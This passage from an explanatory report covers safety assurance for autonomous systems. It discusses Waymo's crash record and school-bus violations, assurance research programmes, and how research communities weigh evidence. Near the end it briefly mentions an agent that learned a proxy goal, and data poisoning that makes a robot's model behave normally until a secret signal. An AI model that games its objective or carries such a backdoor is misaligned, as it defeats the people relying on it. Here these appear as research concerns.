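Using minor crashes to predict deaths assumes that deaths fall when minor crashes do. This is reasonable if the software avoids drunk driving, speeding and inattention, which cause crashes of every severity. It would be wrong if the software prevented thousands of low-speed collisions but occasionally drove into cross traffic at full speed.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in the calculation, but this does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The national average also includes rural roads and motorways, where crashes typically happen at higher speeds than in cities.

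The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four longest-served areas in the first half of 2026, or 3.5 million a week. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, four weeks later the company's cumulative figure would have changed only from 82 to 81 per cent below the human rate. Counting only the new version's crashes would reveal the problem sooner, but in the first week there would be about five injury crashes instead of the usual two or three, a difference that could easily be chance.

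Waymo defends pooling on the grounds that smaller samples give less certain results and that researchers have long pooled data when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's overall effect, but it cannot show that the newest release is as safe as the last. Waymo leaves that judgement to its approval process.

### The crash record up to June 2026

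Waymo's own researchers wrote the newest peer-reviewed comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to nearly five times as many miles, in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million).

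The expected number in the next table is how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges come from applying a standard method for rare events to Waymo's crash counts, and they don't include any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
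| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, partly because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report confirming the severity. If three more crashes qualified, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

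The results for injury crashes vary by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
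| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. In most of them, another driver probably hit the taxi. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Waymo's software has less influence over the driver behind than over how closely its own car follows the one ahead.

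### Is it a fair comparison?

Waymo's crashes are hard to compare with those of human drivers because the two are reported differently. Waymo has to report far more minor contacts than a human driver would. In 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate by nearly half. Without the correction, its rate of injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent lower than that of human drivers, instead of 82 per cent lower.

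Another mistake is to compare the number of crashes with the number of crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous if an analyst compared it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its taxis and human drivers.

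Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where in each city its taxis drive. For example, suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average rate is 2.8. If the taxis do four-fifths of their driving downtown, the adjusted human rate is 5.2. A taxi fleet with a rate of 2.6 would be 50 per cent safer than that, but would appear only 7 per cent safer than the unadjusted average.

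The adjustment makes the result sensitive to the benchmark. Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Any error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore strongly affect the 90 per cent reduction Waymo reports there. The company also cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Its comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and none of its five areas has much snow.

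The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), covering the IIHS study, points out that empty taxis could exaggerate the benefit because fewer people can be injured when nobody is inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the taxi is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 per cent, so empty taxis probably explain little of the difference.

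Unnamed critics cited by Infobae also object that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an ageing national fleet mostly shows the value of automatic braking. The best evidence against this is a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, which compared 25.3 million driverless miles with human drivers in recent models, many of which have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

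### What independent researchers found

The IIHS study is more independent, though it also relied on Waymo for the mileage. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written descriptions in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They first removed duplicates and about a quarter of the remaining incidents, such as those on private land (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Of the 736 crashes left across all companies, only 22 per cent seemed serious enough to report.

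Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be about 60 to 76 per cent. The judgement about what people would report is probably a larger source of error, but the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 driverless Waymo crashes.

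They found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. That agreement is reassuring because the two analyses treated unreported crashes differently. Results for all reportable crashes varied more between cities: 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

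*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes in general, they become a smaller share of the total. The method covers every company that files federal reports, and its results agree with Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But it cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. Outsiders cannot calculate that for Waymo's competitors, because the federal government requires them to report crashes but not miles.

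IIHS's president, David Harkey, concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current reporting system could not monitor a large expansion. Reading each crash description by hand will become impractical as the number of crashes grows.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule, even though it is simpler to state than a safe following distance.

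In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had stopped beside a bus in Atlanta, then driven round the front of it while children were getting off. Waymo said that its car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* The company updated its software in November and formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. (A software recall usually means an update; the cars do not have to return to a workshop.)

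*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued, reaching 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. Both school districts had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, responded that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week.

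One of the violations followed wrong advice from a remote assistant. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, the Waymo car had waited for human advice. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that nobody was hurt.

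Later in 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Other problems led to investigations or recalls. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between that car and the one ahead.

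Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting her, and its model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison reflects the software's fast reactions, but it assumes the human would also have been travelling at 17 mph. If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance from just under 16 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. A careful driver might well have been going that slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating how the software is meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

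### Can a low crash rate excuse bad driving?

Waymo's statistics barely reflect the violations in Austin and Atlanta, because they count illegally passing a bus only if the car hits something. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, argues that companies can use aggregate safety figures as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

An average can also hide a serious danger to a small group. Suppose children near school buses would account for one in 500 of the pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers, or about 0.2 crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars were five times as dangerous to these children, they would injure about one child. Waymo's total would rise from seven pedestrian injury crashes to eight, and the company could still report a reduction of more than 90 per cent.

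Another reason to treat repeated software errors differently from human ones is that Waymo's cars share the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be present in thousands of others until the company corrects it. A human driver who passes a school bus may be distracted or impatient, and a fine might change that person's behaviour. Waymo can correct its whole fleet at once, which is an advantage over human drivers, but in this case the first correction did not work well enough.

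Waymo agrees that its crash statistics do not establish that the cars are safe enough. It uses its safety case to answer that question and describes the crash record as a check after deployment. It also argues against waiting for perfect technology, citing a RAND Corporation study that found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

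That is a strong argument for allowing the service to operate. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing its taxis with ordinary drivers would have led to hundreds more injury crashes. The argument is a weaker defence of Waymo's conduct around school buses, because the school districts asked the company only to suspend rides for a few hours on school days while it fixed the fault, which would have preserved most of the benefit.

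If Waymo published how often its cars encounter stopped school buses and how often they pass them illegally, it could provide better evidence that the problem is solved. By the same calculation as for deaths, about 30,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no more than one in 10,000. A fleet that encounters thousands of stopped buses a week could reach that number within a few months of term time. The absence of citations since March is weaker evidence, because somebody has to record and report a violation before a citation is issued, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

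## Programmes, communities and venues of the field

Waymo supports its safety claims with crash statistics and a safety case, while the researchers who checked ACAS Xu relied on proofs and counterexamples. The two groups belong to different research communities, each with its own conferences, funders and ideas of good evidence. Several public programmes have tried to bring these communities together since 2017.

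### From cyber-physical systems to the NSF calls

Much of the field grew out of research on cyber-physical systems, such as aircraft controls and power grids, in which software and physical processes constantly affect each other. Engineers traditionally assured these systems by following strict development standards and then testing the result. In announcing its Assured Autonomy programme, DARPA (2017) argued that those standards did not extend to machines that learn. The standards were mostly written on the assumption that a human was in control and that the system would not change once in service.

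DARPA also doubted that trials alone could show a machine to be as safe as the human-operated system it replaces. That could take millions of trials and perhaps decades, and simulation gave little confidence about rare disasters. The programme instead asked researchers to specify what a system must do, then build tools that provide evidence that it does so.

DARPA's page on its Assured Autonomy programme describes the aim as "continual assurance". Engineers give a provisional guarantee at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings change. The test problems included Boeing's taxiing aircraft and the BlueROV underwater vehicle. The page directs visitors to a public website for the resulting tools but gives no budget or end date.

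The Computing Community Consortium's workshops had a broader scope. According to CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Series*, the first (October 2019) identified problems, the second (February 2020) reviewed research that might solve them, and the third (July 2020) drew up a roadmap. In the resulting report, *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu and colleagues complained that the United States had no national research programme on assurance. DARPA's programme was already three years old, so they probably meant one that coordinated many agencies and disciplines, including law and ethics. They proposed a network of institutes to do this.

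The next federal programme was narrower. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023, with deadlines that May and in January 2024. According to ExecutiveGov, the first round awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. The philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it. NSF now lists the programme as archived.

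### Safety cases at York

In Britain, the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, launched the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in 2018. The news archive of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy records an investment of more than £1.2 million in research in 2019. Much of the programme's later output was guidance for engineers. In 2021 it published AMLAS, the method used for SMIRK's safety case, and in 2022 it published guidance on complete autonomous systems.

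York also announced a £35 million research facility in 2019, which became the Institute for Safe Autonomy. Research England, the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university paid for it. The institute has more than 100 experts, including engineers, lawyers and political scientists. They study communications and ethics as well as verification and assurance.

The foundation and the university launched the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in April 2024. In March 2025 the centre published a comprehensive approach to safety cases for AI and autonomous systems. A month later it announced funding to study how frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could be used safely in driverless cars.

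York's best-known work starts from the safety argument, while most of the NSF-funded investigators come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. For the warehouse robot, a safety engineer would start with the claim that it does not hit boxes, then ask what evidence would justify this on a real floor. A control theorist would use the equations of motion to derive the distance at which the robot must brake. The safety engineer is more likely to ask about a wet floor, but a persuasive argument can hide weak evidence. The control theorist's answer is exact, but someone else may have to check whether the equations describe the robot.

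The two differ only in emphasis. DARPA's researchers wrote a safety case for the BlueROV, and UL 4600, which requires safety cases, is an American standard. York's researchers have also developed DeepDECS, which generates controllers that are correct by construction even when a neural network handles perception.

### What each community accepts as evidence

The communities overlap, and many researchers publish in several of them. The table lists some of their main venues.

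| Community | Where it publishes | What it usually accepts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | International Symposium on Formal Methods; NASA Formal Methods Symposium | A proof covering every case in a model, or a counterexample |
| Control | IEEE Conference on Decision and Control; *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics* | A theorem about the equations of motion, often with a simulation |
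| Robotics | International Conference on Robotics and Automation; *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* | A working robot, preferably with results from repeated trials |
| Machine learning | NeurIPS; International Conference on Machine Learning | Better scores than earlier methods on shared benchmarks |
| Multi-agent systems | International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems | Agents that make sensible decisions in a realistic task, or a proof about their reasoning |
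| Safety engineering | SAFECOMP; Safety-Critical Systems Symposium | An argument linking each hazard to analyses, tests and operating records |

A result that satisfies one community may not convince another. Astrobee's successful docking in orbit was a notable robotics result, but a formal methods researcher would ask which starting positions the controller can handle. The proof that the rounded ACAS Xu networks are safe at high speed answers that kind of question, but a safety engineer would then ask what happens when the other aircraft turns.

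*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* describes a week-long seminar that tried to bridge such gaps. Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, hosted it in April 2024. The organisers, who included Philip Koopman, said that the safety and machine learning communities had diverged in their approaches, and that better learning algorithms alone would not solve the safety problems. About two-fifths of the 38 participants worked for companies, including Waymo, Bosch and Nvidia, and one came from the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash.

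### Two workshops with the same subject

Two workshop series cover the same subject but draw separate groups of researchers. Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS) belongs to the formal methods community. Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy (AREA) attracts researchers in multi-agent systems and cognitive robotics, who study how machines represent goals and choose between them.

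The organisers of FMAS and AREA held a joint meeting of 30 people at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands in June 2024. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, they say that FMAS often lacks the detailed, industry-scale examples that appear at AREA, while AREA's participants tend not to know the latest formal methods.

One of the meeting's case studies, which combines the two kinds of work, concerns Care-O-bot, a robot that assists people in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. High-level rules control its movements and speech, and residents can create new behaviours from existing ones. Researchers verified properties of the robot's decisions using model checking, which explores every state of a model. They also provided support for verifying the behaviours that residents add. In another study, a program monitored whether an overhead robot kept a safe distance from a human worker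 in a simulated warehouse competition.

The meeting produced a shared research roadmap and plans for a special journal issue. An IEEE-sponsored conference series on engineering reliable autonomous systems also started in 2024. These suggest that the communities are in contact, but it is too early to say whether they have changed how they work. The report lists only one participant from a company, so the meeting did more to connect academics with each other than with industry.

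### Safe, assured, trustworthy or reliable?

The field's names emphasise different things, although researchers do not use them consistently.

- **Safe autonomy** emphasises the absence of harm.
- **Assured autonomy** emphasises the evidence that justifies confidence. DARPA's programme wanted evidence of correct function as well as safety, since a military drone that harms nobody may still fail its mission.
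- **Trustworthy autonomy** is usually broader. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, attacks and misuse.
- **Reliable autonomy** suggests consistent performance, but the FMAS and AREA organisers also use it to cover safety and correctness.

The University of York has both an Institute for Safe Autonomy and a Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and their work overlaps, so the name a group uses is a poor guide to what it has shown.

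### Combining models with learning

Joseph Sifakis argued in *Autonomous Systems* (2018) that machine learning is essential for autonomy but meets only a small part of its needs. In *Autonomics* (2019), David Harel, Assaf Marron and Sifakis, computer scientists who work on modelling and verification, called for a common engineering foundation for autonomous systems. Sifakis and Harel developed the case for a hybrid design in their 2023 paper.

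The two main alternatives both have weaknesses. Traditional engineering often follows the V-model, in which engineers write requirements for the whole system, divide them among its parts, then check the parts and work back up to the whole. This assumes that engineers know the requirements at the start and can understand every part, and neither is true for an autonomous car. With an end-to-end neural network, engineers don't have to specify each part, but nobody can fully explain the network's decisions or rigorously validate it.

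Sifakis and Harel propose using machine learning mainly for perception and explicit models for decisions. They divide decisions into three levels by timescale: avoiding a collision, carrying out a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and completing the journey. Engineers can check each level separately, but Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that engineers would still have to show that the levels work together.

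They also suggest "relative verification", which means proving the conventional parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. Suppose a proof shows that the warehouse robot never hits a box it has detected, and tests show that its detector misses at most one box in 10,000. Then

$$\Pr[\text{collision}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{box missed}] + \Pr[\text{collision and box detected}] \;\le\; 0.0001 + 0$$

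A robot that encounters 200 boxes a day would hit at most about one every 50 days on average. Given the proof, researchers can assess safety by measuring the detector's error rate, but the measured rate applies only in conditions like those of the tests.

### From design-time correctness to runtime checks

The second part of Sifakis and Harel's argument concerns risks that engineers cannot foresee. In traditional risk analysis, engineers list the hazards and design a defence against each one. Sifakis and Harel cite a study that lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, which can combine in 15,400 ways in pairs alone. They therefore see a shift from trying to make a system correct at design time to relying on a trusted monitor and backup at runtime, as in Auto GCAS.

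Sifakis and Harel consider formal verification of a whole group of autonomous machines infeasible. One reason is a mathematical result that no general algorithm can verify every system with an arbitrary number of interacting parts. Groups can also fail even when each member behaves correctly. For example, four cars that arrive at a four-way stop together can wait for each other forever, each obeying the right-of-way rule. Sifakis and Harel conclude that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate the whole system. But they argue that a low accident rate per simulated mile is not enough, because a million easy miles may reveal less than a few difficult situations.

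The Uber car in Tempe, described earlier, already combined learned perception with explicit rules, and it failed because of how the two interacted. Engineers who use a hybrid design therefore also need to specify what the decision-making software requires from perception, as researchers do with perception contracts.

The claim about groups is too broad. A proof about a particular system is possible even though no algorithm works for every system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that cars will not collide if all road users follow the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The proof depends on strong assumptions, but it covers more than one vehicle.

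Runtime checks also still leave a lot of design-time work. Sifakis and Harel say that engineers must still build the trusted parts from models and validate them, and that the monitor must act early enough for the backup to succeed. SOTER's simulations included crashes in which the backup ran too late. Runtime assurance can therefore be seen as a way to reduce how much engineers have to prove, because they can concentrate on the monitor, the backup and the switch between them.

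*IDDMBSE* (2026) takes a more favourable view of traditional engineering. It keeps the V-model and adds data-driven work at every step, concentrating on areas where the engineers' models are weak. For instance, the equations of motion may predict a robot's braking distance well but not how often its camera misses a dark box, so engineers would test the camera more. The method comes with three software tools, one of which combines formal, data-driven and runtime verification. This suggests that engineers can adapt the V-model instead of abandoning it. Building hybrid and end-to-end versions of the same vehicle and comparing their failures would provide better evidence on the wider argument.

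### What engineers were using in 2019

A survey reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) suggests that neural networks did not control most autonomous machines in 2019, despite the impression that research on autonomy can give. The survey covered autonomous components, such as vision-based navigation or software that diagnoses faults on a spacecraft. Its 38 respondents, who were practitioners and researchers, described 58 components.

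| Method | Share of components |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules | 35% |
| Planning systems | 22% |
| Statistical and filtering methods | 18% |
| Machine learning | 12% |

Most of the machine learning took place before the components went into operation. Only 3 per cent of components kept learning in service, and DARPA had said that existing standards could not handle this kind of learning.

The survey also suggests that formal methods had little influence on practice. Respondents specified requirements in ordinary language more than twice as often as in a formal notation. They mostly used simulation, testing and manual reviews to check autonomous components. Automated analysis of models, the category closest to formal verification, was the least common method, at 3 per cent. Only 24 per cent said their system had gone through certification, although 45 per cent worked on applications where a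 failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

These figures are a weak guide to current practice. The data are seven years old, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to see what has changed. The 12 per cent represents about seven components, so even with a random sample the true share could have been between about 6 and 23 per cent. The researchers instead recruited respondents through their contacts, mailing lists and conferences. Forty per cent of respondents worked in the space industry and only 9 per cent in the car industry, perhaps because carmakers often forbid employees to discuss their work. The survey is better evidence that many autonomous machines worked without learning than of how common learning was overall.

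### Priorities and regulation in aviation

AIAA names two critical gaps in its 2025 white paper: assuring the safety of autonomous aircraft and spacecraft, and training people to build them. Some aerospace degrees don't require linear algebra, which most machine learning depends on. AIAA wants every engineering graduate to know basic probability and statistics, and aerospace students to be able to write fairly complex programs.

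AIAA recommends that engineers manage risk instead of trying to prove that a system is safe. Aviation engineers usually rate a risk by its severity and probability. Probability works for a pump that wears out after a measurable number of hours, but not for a neural network that gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives a particular input. AIAA also recommends judging each check by its "return on assurance", meaning how much safety it adds for its cost. Operating limits can also reduce risk, so a drone that flies only over empty farmland may need less design assurance than one that flies over a city.

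This is sensible where engineers can estimate the value of a check. But AIAA itself says the safety gained from existing procedures is hard to measure, which would also make it hard to decide which ones to drop.

AIAA also recommends more research on runtime assurance and on voting, in which several independent systems estimate the same quantity and the aircraft combines their answers. It thinks formal performance contracts could be brittle in unexpected situations. Voting helps if the systems fail independently, but fog could mislead three cameras at once. The task force's leader, Kerianne Hobbs, specialises in runtime assurance, so the support for it is unsurprising.

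Regulators have moved cautiously. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that are fixed before release from those that continue to learn in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance the same year on machine learning that assists people or works with them, and left more independent systems for later. Both agencies favour the systems that existing certification methods can handle most easily. Participants at the workshop that produced *Science of Safe AI* wanted new methods for aircraft that steer by camera, because their perception and control are too closely connected to certify separately.

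### Contact with wider AI safety

The NSF programme connected this field with research on the risks of AI in general, and covered generative AI as well as autonomous machines. Open Philanthropy placed its $5 million grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", not transport or robotics. In an announcement, NSF (2023) warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". The simulated agent that learned to travel to a green square instead of the goal is a simple example.

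The organisers of the February 2025 workshop also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing, because most of the funded investigators came from control and formal methods. Much of the discussion concerned foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. One working group considered attacks on these models, including data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data. A robot that uses a poisoned model might behave normally until it receives a secret signal. Participants thought researchers had neglected this danger in robots and in models that use software tools.

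*Science of Safe AI* also argues that companies give safety lower priority because it is hard to profit from, so governments should fund the research. It names four communities whose ideas the field needs: formal methods, machine learning theory, foundation models and human-AI interaction. Control theory is not on the list, although many of the funded investigators trained in it.

The workshop report also cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending this style of assurance to AI systems in general. Their approach needs a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that model. For the warehouse robot, these would be the equations of motion, the rule that the gap to the box must stay above zero, and the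 theorem prover. The paper's other authors include Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia, who worked on SOTER and VerifAI.

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, backed a related programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million, several times the NSF's first round of awards. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

The main objection is that the model and the specification become much harder to write as the AI's task broadens. A few equations can describe a robot's braking, but a model for an AI that manages a hospital would have to predict how patients and staff respond, and nobody has a formula for harm to a patient. If the model leaves out an important effect, the AI can be dangerous even though the proof is correct, just as the warehouse robot can hit the box on a wet floor. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that guarantees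 may have to be probabilistic and that models will be imperfect. Their approach is most plausible for bounded tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and can measure when those models are wrong.
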